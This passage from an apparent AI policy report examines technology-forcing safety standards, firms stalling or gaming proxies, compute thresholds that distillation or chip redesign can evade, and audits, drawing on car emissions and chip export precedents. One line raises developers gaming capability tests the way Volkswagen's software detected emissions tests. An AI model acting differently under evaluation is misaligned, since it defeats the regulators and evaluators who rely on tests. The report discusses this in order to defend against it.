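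The main weakness of trailing standards is that they demand no more than the best firm already does. If no AI developer could stop its models from helping to make a biological weapon, a rule based on the best of them would approve all of them. Congress partly addressed this problem for toxic pollutants by requiring the EPA to consider within eight years whether the remaining risk called for tighter limits. Firms may also hold back if they expect good performance to lead to stricter rules, which economists call the ratchet effect.

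### Which design today's AI duties resemble

California's SB 53 ties each large developer to its own practice, because the developer writes the safety framework that it must follow. This is weaker than the American floor for toxic pollutants and Top Runner, which both tie every company to the best performers. The law requires a developer to describe how it takes account of recognised standards and the industry's best practice, which is easier than matching that practice. The duty also does not become stricter when the best developers improve. In that respect SB 53 resembles the frozen fuel economy standard, although carmakers at least had a number to meet.

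The European Union comes closer to following the best performers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using methods that reflect the "state of the art". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies the same idea to safety more broadly. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign its safety chapter promise to adopt a state-of-the-art framework for managing serious risks.

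The code defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available at a given time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Both can become stricter without new legislation, because a framework at the forefront in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027. In principle, this protects the code from the long freeze that weakened the fuel economy rules.

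The wording leaves the Commission with the question that divided the EPA and the cement makers. It is unclear whether developers would have to adopt a new safeguard that researchers had shown to work in a laboratory but that no company had yet used on a public model. It would be sensible for the Commission to follow the American judges' approach, relying on tests rather than speculation and expecting more of developers when they have more time.

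Measurement is the harder problem. American officials could compare pounds of dust per ton, and Japanese officials kilowatt-hours per refrigerator. But developers have no agreed test for the strength of a safeguard, so two companies with very different protection could both claim to be at the state of the art. The Commission would need a way to compare them before it could tell the weaker one to catch up.

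The small number of leading developers also affects which formula would work. For an industry with fewer than 30 plants, the American rule for existing plants sets the standard at the average of the best five. The example has only four developers, which block 70%, 60%, 40% and none of the attempts, so the rule would average all four and require just 42.5%, which A and B already exceed. The American rule for new plants, which requires each to match the best similar plant, would require 70%. It would also suit AI better, because companies release new models so often that nearly every important model would soon count as new.

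## When do companies meet a forcing standard, and when do they stall?

A company facing a standard that nobody can yet meet can pay for the research, or it can do little, tell the government the task is impossible and ask for more time. American carmakers did some of both in the 1970s. Which option is better for the company depends largely on whether it believes the government will enforce the standard.

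### Why companies may not believe the threat

A government can easily pass a strict law, but enforcing it against an industry that isn't ready can be very hard. To enforce the original 1975 emissions limits on schedule, the US government might have had to take most new cars off the market. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the government has good reason to announce it and good reason to abandon it when the deadline comes. Gersbach and Glazer point out in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that companies can exploit this. The rule works only if companies make investments they can't reverse, so they can force the regulator to cancel it by refusing to invest.

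Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, pointed out that if companies always expected the government to give in, as this reasoning implies, none would invest. Yet carmakers did eventually fit pollution controls. Kleit's explanation is that companies can't be sure who will make the final decision. The agency in charge wants to enforce the standard because it answers to the congressional committee that wrote it. The president considers the cost to the whole country and would relax the standard for an unprepared industry, but may not be able to overrule the agency.

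In Kleit's model, a company that is certain of relief does no early research. The president sets the relaxed standard a fixed distance above whatever the company has already achieved, so early progress only moves the target up. A company that is certain of enforcement invests the ideal amount. In the last period of the model, a company that is unsure invests this share of the ideal amount:

share = (1 − p)(1 + r) / (1 + r(1 − p))

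Here p is the chance of relief, and r is the cost of a last-minute improvement divided by the cost of an early one of the same size. If r is 3, a company that puts the chance of relief at 50% makes 80% of the ideal investment, and one that puts it at 80% still makes half. A threat that companies mostly disbelieve can therefore still lead to substantial investment, provided that waiting is expensive. The formula assumes that a company can always comply at the last minute if it pays enough, which may not be true of a safeguard that takes years to develop.

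Granting relief also shows companies that the president can overrule the agency, so they stop preparing for the next standard. A president might refuse relief just to keep companies unsure whether they would get it later, though Kleit adds that one facing an election may care more about voters today. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked for easier fuel economy standards for the following model years, and the government agreed only when those years were starting. If it had refused, they would have had no time to redesign their cars and could have complied only by changing the mix of cars they sold.

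### How one early complier can change the outcome

Suppose four companies face a new standard. Complying costs each of them 2, and exclusion from the market costs 10. A company that complies avoids exclusion. If q is the chance that the government enforces the rule against a company that hasn't complied, stalling costs 10q on average, so a company complies only if q is above 0.2.

But q depends on what the other companies do. If nobody complies, enforcement would take every product off the market, so suppose q is only 0.1. Once one company complies, customers have something to buy and the others can't easily call the standard impossible, so q rises to 0.5.

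| What the other three do | Average cost of stalling | Cost of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them stall | 1 | 2 | Stall |
| At least one complies | 5 | 2 | Comply |

The industry is stable when every company stalls or when every company complies, because in either case a company that changed course alone would lose money. Stalling costs the companies 4 in total and complying costs them 8, so they have a reason to agree among themselves not to try. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) cites research on a "cartel of silence" among engineers that kept a government from tightening its rules. The US Justice Department accused the carmakers of something similar in a 1969 lawsuit.

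One early complier can move the whole industry from stalling to complying, but a company needs a reason to go first, because doing so costs it 2 and avoids an average loss of only 1. A company that could comply for 0.8 would do so whatever the others did, and the other three would follow. The government could also create an early complier by paying one company slightly more than 1.

The EPA delayed the 1975 limits even though Honda had met them. Honda was too small to supply the American market, so barring the other carmakers would have left most buyers without a car. An early complier raises q only if customers can switch to it.

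Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, found the same two outcomes in a more formal model. Many identical companies decide whether to invest, and the regulator then sets one limit for all of them. The more companies invest, the less it costs to cut pollution, so the regulator sets a stricter limit, which makes investing more worthwhile. The regulator looks unpredictable to each company, but the real uncertainty is about what other companies will do. Karp also found that only one outcome remains if each company has slightly different private information about the market. The existence of two outcomes may therefore be partly a product of the model's simplified assumptions.

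A regulator can try to use this effect by making a stricter standard more likely as more companies become able to meet it. Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf (2021), in *Green Technology Development and Adoption*, concluded that this encourages new technology more effectively than a policy that ignores how many companies are ready. But in a highly competitive industry, a regulator that reacts too aggressively may discourage the first developer, probably because a clean product attracts fewer extra customers once every competitor has to offer one.

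### Threatening a payment instead of a ban

A government could also replace the ban with a penalty that it would be willing to impose. Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose taxing companies that don't invest and giving the proceeds to those that do. For two of the companies in the example, this could mean replacing the threat of exclusion with a rule that if only one complies, the other must pay it 3.

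| | B stalls | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| **A stalls** | A pays 0 | A pays 3 |
| **A complies** | A gains 1 (receives 3, spends 2) | A pays 2 |

Company A does better by complying whatever company B does, and the same is true for B, so both comply and the government never collects the tax. They would both have been better off stalling together, but neither can trust the other to do so. The threat is believable because carrying it out would move money between companies rather than close a factory.

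The scheme works less well if companies compete mainly by cutting prices. Breitscheidel and Gersbach found that it could then get only one of the two companies to invest. The scheme also requires the government to know which companies have complied.

Gersbach and Glazer reach a similar result with tradeable permits, like those Congress introduced for sulfur dioxide in 1990. They show that permits can stop companies from stalling, even if nobody ends up trading any, whereas an emissions tax alone may not. Karp's model helps explain why. When few companies invest, permits are scarce and expensive, so a company that invests saves a lot of money. Stalling together is therefore unstable, because each company would profit from investing while the others stall.

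### Hiding what is possible

Even when the government is certain to enforce its rules, companies may have a reason to stall if it bases the next rule on their current performance. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed this problem for businesses whose planners set future targets this way. A manager has to weigh the reward for doing well now against a harder target later, and the resulting incentive to hold back is called the ratchet effect. Soviet factories were an early example, according to Bhaskar (2014), since a manager who met the plan got a higher target in later years.

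Suppose a law requires every AI developer to match the best safeguard in use. Developer B, which blocks 70% of misuse attempts, discovers how to block 85%, but the stricter safeguard would turn away some honest customers and cost B $30 million a year. If B uses it, 85% becomes the legal minimum and B can't return to 70%. If B keeps quiet, the minimum stays at 70%.

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modeled this choice for carmakers. The model assumes that the regulator can't commit to a standard in advance and doesn't know how much the industry is capable of. If the carmakers decide together how much to invest, they have an incentive to invest too little. The model treats the industry as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out any advantage one carmaker might gain over another.

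Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, added competition. In the model, the regulator announces a standard, companies do research that makes compliance cheaper, and the regulator then revises the standard to whatever is best for society. Everyone has the same information, and research always succeeds. Puller compared this regulator with one that can't revise the standard, in industries with one company and with two.

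| Industry | Can the regulator revise the standard? | Final cut in pollution per unit | Share of the possible benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | No | 90% | 98% |
| One company | Yes | 77% | 83% |
| Two companies | No | 98% | 100% |
| Two companies | Yes | 97% | 99% |

A company with no competitors does no research if the regulator can revise the standard, because research would only bring a stricter one. With two companies, the problem almost disappears. If one holds back on research, the other can develop a cheaper method, and the regulator will tighten the standard and leave the first with higher costs.

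Laboratory experiments gave similar results. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) simulated jobs in which employers demanded more after workers worked hard. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. Real managers may not hold back much either. *The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good results, but that managers then thought their new targets were easier than the old ones. Both studies are about employment, where an employer who asks for too much may lose good staff, a risk regulators don't face to the same extent.

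Intense competition, as in Puller's model, could also explain why Japanese manufacturers often beat their Top Runner forecasts even though doing so led to stricter targets.

### When the leader wants a stricter rule

Competition helps because a strict rule can hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) described this as a general business strategy, with lobbying for regulation as one example. In the example above, suppose Developer A could reach 85% only with a clumsy safeguard that drove away many more customers, and that B would earn $40 million from those who switched. B would then gain $10 million a year by revealing its method and supporting the higher standard. If A could copy the method, no customers would switch and B would lose $30 million.

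Copying has the same effect in Puller's model. When each of two companies can use 80% or more of what the other discovers, neither does any research. The final cut in pollution falls from 97% to 90%, and the benefit to society falls from 99% of the maximum possible to about 91%.

The result also depends on how much higher the weaker company's compliance costs are. If they are somewhat higher, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep that company competitive, so the leader has almost no reason to do research. The D.C. Circuit had the same worry about Ford and General Motors in 1973. If the weaker company's costs are much higher, the leader does a lot of research and drives it out of the market, and the regulator accepts this because the air is much cleaner. If its costs are higher still, the regulator sets no standard. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the numbers and equations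 used, so they show what can happen, not how often it does.

Puller gives several cases in which companies seem to have followed this strategy. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. DuPont, a leader in finding substitutes for chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt competitors.

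In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator research on cleaner gasoline, and the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with a pending patent Unocal hadn't mentioned. Courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The standards did require cleaner gasoline, but Unocal had helped shape them and could then charge its competitors for meeting them.

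### Would AI developers invest or stall?

Economists built these models for polluting industries, so applying them to AI requires inference. Even work on AI tends to assume that enforcement is possible. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of AI developers and the companies that build on their models, assumes that a regulator can run well-designed audits backed by large enough fines. It still finds that a minimum safety requirement backfires under some conditions. The examples in this section concern the earlier problem of whether companies would expect to be fined at all.

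In some ways a threat against AI developers is more believable than the threat against carmakers was. A government could block a new model and still let businesses use the old ones. Customers could also switch to another developer's model of similar quality, whereas nobody could have replaced General Motors in 1975. The US government's export controls on Anthropic's best models showed that it will restrict a leading developer. But it announced no standard in advance, so developers learned little about whether it would enforce one.

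But a milder ban is also a weaker threat. If a developer can keep selling its old model, it may lose only 4 from exclusion instead of 10, in which case it will invest only if the chance of enforcement is above 0.5. If customers quickly abandon old models, the loss would be closer to 10. The threat is probably strongest against a developer whose business depends on having the newest model and whose customers can easily switch to a competitor.

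Competition among a handful of developers should also help. In Puller's model, two competitors are enough to remove most of the reason to hold back, as long as they don't collude. Because developers keep their safeguards secret, the leader has more reason to invest in them. A regulator that made developers publish their methods would make the laggards safer but might discourage the next improvement.

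The leader's support for strict rules is then useful information, whatever its motive. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that technology companies have strong incentives to promote the rules they are best placed to satisfy. It adds that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge make AI especially prone to regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the bodies that regulate them. The Unocal case shows that this danger is real. But a developer that asks for a limit, as some laboratories now do, has probably judged that it can comply more cheaply than its rivals, and an outsider would struggle to learn this any other way.

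Forcing is also harder with AI than it was with cars because foreign competitors can avoid the rules more easily. Foreign carmakers had to meet the same exhaust limits as American ones to sell in the United States. A government can apply its AI rules to foreign companies in the same way, but it can't easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model and running it. American developers could argue that a ban would send their customers to Chinese competitors.

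AI companies already make arguments of this kind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they use the rivalry with China to ask for lenient rules at home. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included an earlier version of the argument, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995), in *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, modelled what happens when a government accepts such arguments. The government wants cleaner technology but also wants a domestic company to develop it, so it threatens to impose the standard early with some probability. The more it values a successful domestic technology, the less likely the company is to develop one. They write that governments that care "too much too openly" about competitiveness "are taken hostage".

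If one developer complied early, the argument about China would weaken, because customers of the barred models would have a domestic alternative. The argument would weaken much less if the safeguard made that alternative noticeably worse than a foreign model without the safeguard. In that case, q might stay below 0.2, and the other developers would continue to stall.

Companies also know things that regulators don't. The EPA's tests of Honda's engine showed that the 1975 limits could be met. Evaluators can test a released AI model, but they can't see the safeguards that its developer tried and rejected. When every developer reports that a demand is impossible, the regulator can't tell whether they tried and failed or never tried.

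Independent researchers could make the regulator less dependent on what AI companies choose to reveal by showing that a safeguard works on an open-weight model, much as Engelhard developed its converter outside the car industry. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, found that longer delays before a new standard takes effect tend to increase the regulated industry's own research but discourage outside developers. A long deadline might lead AI companies to do more research but leave the regulator more dependent on what they disclose.

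The biggest difference is that exhaust was easy to test, while no agreed test shows that a model is aligned, meaning it reliably acts as its developers intend. An unreliable test weakens the incentive to invest even if the government enforces it firmly. Suppose exclusion again costs 10, a safe model costs 2 to develop, and the government bars half of the models that fail its test. The table shows the average cost to a developer if 90% of unsafe models fail the test.

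| Share of safe models that the test wrongly fails | Cost of stalling | Cost of developing a safe model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 2 | Comply |
| 20% | 4.5 | 3 | Comply |
| 60% | 4.5 | 5 | Stall |

In the last row, the test catches nearly every unsafe model, but a developer that did the work would still have a 30% chance of exclusion, so it does better to save the 2 and risk being excluded. Raising the penalty wouldn't necessarily help, because honest developers would face it too. If exclusion cost 12, stalling would cost 5.4 on average and complying 5.6. The developer would comply only if exclusion cost more than about 13, and at that point a safe model would face an average penalty of 4, twice what it cost to develop.

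## How do companies comply with a threshold without doing what it was meant to achieve?

A company can satisfy the letter of a costly rule without achieving its purpose. Regulators can rarely measure what they care about, so they measure a proxy, such as a car's fuel use in a laboratory or the compute used to train an AI model. The company can then change only the proxy. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in monetary policy that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The best evidence of how far companies go comes from the car industry.

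### Why companies cluster beside a line

The United States taxes new cars that use a lot of fuel, and the tax rises in jumps that economists call notches. The tax on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon is $1,000, while a car rated at 22.5 is not taxed. Over 10,000 miles, the second car uses about two gallons less fuel. A carmaker whose new model comes out at 22.4 has a strong reason to raise it to 22.5, but the tax gives it no reason to go further.

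The fuel economy labels on American cars create notches too, because they show whole numbers. A rating of 29.4 becomes 29 on the label, and 29.5 becomes 30. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their ratings just enough to qualify for a lower tax or a better label. The rules therefore encouraged tiny improvements in cars already near a notch and did little for the rest.

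Japan's fuel economy targets, part of the Top Runner programme, get easier in steps as cars get heavier. If cars of up to 1,265 kilograms must reach 16 kilometres per litre and the next group only 13, a few extra kilograms can lower a car's target by almost a fifth. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) compared the number of cars just above each weight cutoff with the number expected if weights were spread smoothly. From the excess, they estimated that carmakers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms.

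Making cars heavier to get an easier target worked against the purpose of the law, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to other people in a crash, and Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that this costs society around $1 billion a year. But the weight steps had a sensible purpose, since a uniform target is much harder to meet with a large car than with a small one. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets worked better than a uniform target unless companies could trade credits with each other.

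Notches also affect which companies a law covers. Ito and Sallee cite research showing that some American livestock farmers kept their operations small to stay under a size limit for federal rules. But research on the Clean Air Act, which exempts plants below a certain size in polluted counties, found that companies moved to counties with looser rules and found no evidence that they changed their size.

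### Passing the test without improving the car

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and it began enforcing the limit in 2012. No carmaker met the limit when it was announced, and companies that left their cars unchanged would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. The standard was demanding and the penalty was believable, which should have led companies to invest.

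The official emissions figure came from a laboratory test in which a driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill. Carmakers paid the testing companies and had considerable freedom under the rules in how they prepared the car. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the laboratory figures with the fuel records of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers.

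For cars built before 2007, the gap between fuel use in tests and on the road was small and fairly stable. For 2014 models it averaged more than 50%, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would, on average, use more than 6 on the road. Reynaert and Sallee concluded that about 65% of the improvement shown by the tests since the policy began did not occur on the road.

Most of these drivers had company cars and their employers paid for the fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could have widened the gap in every year, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew so sharply once fines and taxes depended on the test. The growth was also similar for all carmakers.

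Buyers may even have gained. In the simulations, gaming the test let carmakers avoid expensive changes and charge less, and the lower prices benefited buyers more than accurate ratings would have. Carmakers and buyers therefore had little reason to complain, while the extra emissions harmed the public. An AI company's customers might similarly prefer a cheap safeguard that passes a test to an effective one that blocks more of their requests.

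Competition made the problem worse. The standard roughly tripled what one carmaker could gain by gaming the test if its rivals complied honestly. In Puller's model, competition encourages companies to invest in meeting a standard, but it can also encourage them to fake compliance if that is cheaper.

Volkswagen passed emissions tests through outright fraud. In September 2015 the EPA announced that the company had put software in its diesel cars that recognised an official test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the first signs of the fraud by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

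A developer could game capability tests in a similar way, so regulators would need to compare the results with what the model does for real users, much as the researchers did with the cars.

### Chips designed to fit under an export limit

The closest parallel to AI's compute thresholds is the US restriction on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast it exchanged data with other chips.

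Nvidia needed a licence to sell its A100 AI chip in China. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made a similar version of the newer H100, called the H800.

Slower links between chips matter because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But good engineers could partly make up for the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024 and comparable to leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800 chips.

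In October 2023 the department rewrote the rule, which now required a licence for the A800 and H800. The department dropped the limit on link speed and relied on processing performance, which it calculates by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. It also limited performance per square millimetre of chip, so that customers couldn't get round the rule by combining many small but powerful chips.

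Nvidia responded with the H20. Its performance score was about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold for the next level of restrictions. The H20 calculated far more slowly than the H100, but its memory was faster, which made it good at answering users' questions. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule (4,800 and 600) | 2023 rule |
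|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

The 2022 rule measured the wrong quantity, because Nvidia could reduce link speed without making the chip much less useful to its customers. It also applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could choose which one to stay under. If either limit had been enough to require a licence, the A800 would have needed one from the start.

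### What training compute leaves out

Training compute has similar gaps, because developers can make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to the count. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a large one's outputs. If a developer spends 3 × 10^26 operations on the large model and 4 × 10^24 on the small one, the small model's own compute is below both the American and European thresholds, however much of the large one's ability it gains. Maldonado lists other techniques that compress or adapt a large model, with similar results.

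Companies can also comply with a threshold without achieving its purpose through later training. A small amount of additional training can make a big difference, and whether the law recognises this matters more than whether it counts the compute used.

A model can also do better if it uses more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. Its training compute would then fall from the American threshold to a tenth of the European one.

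Every answer requires the extra compute, which makes it expensive to offer such a model to millions of people. But somebody who wants to design a weapon may need only a few good answers, and a government or large company could afford many. The developer also can't know in advance how much compute its customers will use, especially if it publishes the model's weights.

### What the statutes count

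The three state laws and the EU's AI Act count later training toward their thresholds, but not compute used for answering. Under the state laws, a distilled model has to pass 10^26 operations on its own to be covered.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original law covered distilled models but applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models overall. A hobbyist who distilled a model at home would have had no duties under the law, so removing the distillation rule mainly benefited large companies.

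The law may also miss a model that two companies build in turn. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the model's total passes the 10^26 threshold but neither company's does. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have dealt with some of these cases because, according to the California Assembly analysis, it had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model.

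The table applies the current laws to four invented models.

| Model | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains it with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| A second company adds the 2 × 10^25 instead | Probably neither company covered | First company's model covered |
| A small model distilled from a larger one, with 4 × 10^24 operations in total | Not covered | Not covered automatically, but the Commission can designate it |
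| A model trained with 6 × 10^25 that spends hours on each answer | Not covered | Covered because of its training compute |

New York anticipated some simpler forms of avoidance. It combines the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't stay under the $500 million limit by moving sales to a subsidiary. Its definition of a "person" includes a group acting together, so two companies that deliberately split a training run might still count as one developer.

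### Who checks the figures

Regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none had an independent technical way to check the reported figures or detect unreported training runs.

New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every two years giving the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The law doesn't specifically require the statement to include training compute, although the state office that receives it can ask for more information. A developer that believes it is below the threshold doesn't have to file, so the office may have no document to check.

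Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits should help show whether covered developers follow the law, but they don't help the state find a developer that has wrongly decided the law doesn't apply to it.

Cloud companies' billing records could provide a partial check. Ansari considers this the most readily available method, though it doesn't cover developers with their own data centres, and records from several providers are hard to combine. Software can also identify AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but researchers haven't shown that it works as well when customers try to disguise their training.

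Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are AI training, and its software correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others, such as weather simulations. An official would have to investigate about 96 jobs to find the 48 training jobs.

Chips could also count their own operations. Some Nvidia chips already have counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and they aren't secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become common. Even with meters, someone would have to decide which operations belong to which model, since developers use much of their compute for experiments.

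### Avoidance and ordinary efficiency

A developer may stay below a threshold to avoid the law, or because it has found a cheaper way to train its model. A dangerous model escapes scrutiny either way, but a penalty for deliberate avoidance won't bring a developer that has become more efficient under the law.

Nobody appears to have documented a case of a developer keeping a model below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a legal duty. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because clustering just below a threshold would be hard to see. Economists who studied cars had official figures for large numbers of vehicles, while AI researchers have estimates, many of them rough, for a few dozen large models. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations might appear anywhere between about 5 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26.

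Developers also have strong reasons to save compute regardless of the law. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in rented chips, so halving the compute saves $35 million. If complying with the law cost $1 million, a developer would gain far more from saving compute than from avoiding the law.

The law is more likely to affect a developer whose planned run is just over the threshold. Cutting a run from 1.05 × 10^26 to just under 10^26 would save about $3.5 million in chips and avoid the $1 million in duties, probably with little loss of ability. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 would have to cut its compute by two thirds, which could make the model much weaker. A model far below the threshold is therefore more likely than one just below it to be that size for reasons unrelated to the law.

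Most of Anthropic's recent models fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the company doesn't seem to be keeping them there to avoid the law. If it were, it would be unlikely to argue for lowering the threshold, as it has. A developer has little reason to redesign a model to avoid publishing a report, but it may have a strong reason if the law changes so that crossing the threshold brings an expensive audit or a ban on release.

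### How a law can make avoidance harder

One defence is to use several measures and let any of them trigger the law. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds that four specify compute limits. One of the four, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations, and would also ban using more than 10^23 after the first stage of training. A developer that used 5 × 10^23 operations in the first stage and 2 × 10^23 afterwards would be within the first limit but over the second.

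Another proposal, by Miotti and others, combines a ban on training runs above 10^27 operations with a ban on computing clusters that perform more than 10^19 operations per second. A cluster at the speed limit would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training limit. Even if a developer lied about its training compute, officials could use the hardware it owned to estimate the maximum possible amount.

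The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most requirements in California's SB 53 apply only if a developer passes both the compute and the revenue limit. This protects small companies, but as with the 2022 chip rule, there are two ways to avoid the requirements, since staying under either limit is enough.

Designation powers deal better with changes that lawmakers didn't foresee. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, whether a developer stayed under it through efficiency, distillation or deliberate avoidance. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to let China do AI, the department would control it the next day. But the H20 stayed free of a licence requirement for more than a year after that.

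A broad power to designate models makes it harder for companies to plan, and officials can use it unfairly. Officials also have to know that a model exists and what it can do before they can designate it. Requiring companies to notify the regulator about smaller models would help with this and take little effort.

Anti-avoidance clauses, such as New York's original distillation rule, work best against methods that lawmakers can describe in advance. They give developers more certainty than a designation power but don't catch new techniques. A clause that depended on a developer's motive would be harder to enforce, since the developer could nearly always say it wanted to save money.

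Audits are the best defence against false figures if auditors can see more than the company chooses to show them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, with auditors seeing how a company allocates its compute.

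They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. In the European fuel tests, for example, carmakers paid the companies that tested their cars. Repeated checks after release would help too, because a model and its safeguards can change within days of an audit.

Lawmakers could also make duties increase gradually with compute. Suppose a law required $100,000 of tests for every 10^25 operations instead of $1 million of tests at 10^26. A developer that cut its run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 would save about $50,000 instead of $1 million, so it would have much less reason to do so. It would still save a little by using less compute, just as carmakers can still get an easier target under current American fuel economy standards by making a car slightly larger.

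Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident, can't increase gradually because doing only part of them isn't useful. Testing and auditing are easier to adjust. A regulator could require a few standard tests for a model trained with 10^25 operations, a wider set at 5 × 10^25 and a full audit at 2 × 10^26, while keeping the cost of each step small compared with that of the training run.

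## How can a threshold be revised once the frontier has moved?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date even if every developer reports honestly and nobody tries to stay under it. Updating it is complicated because lawmakers may need to raise or lower it, depending on what they meant it to cover.

### Why the right line can move in two directions

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold at 10^26 training operations because only the leading developers use that many. As training runs grow, smaller companies reach 10^26 too, so the threshold has to rise to keep covering only the leaders. Now suppose lawmakers chose the same number because a model trained with that many operations could help an amateur make a biological weapon. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, so the threshold has to fall.

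Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the threshold would have to fall. They needed one scale for all models, because a benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a curve that gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model scores 50% when the two numbers are equal. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 gets 1.60 and its GPT-5 gets 2.65.

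They then assumed that capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is algorithmic quality. They measured k alone using families of Meta's Llama models trained in the same way at several sizes, so that only the compute differed. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

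The sixfold figure is uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold fall, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large runs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an older estimate of a halving every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

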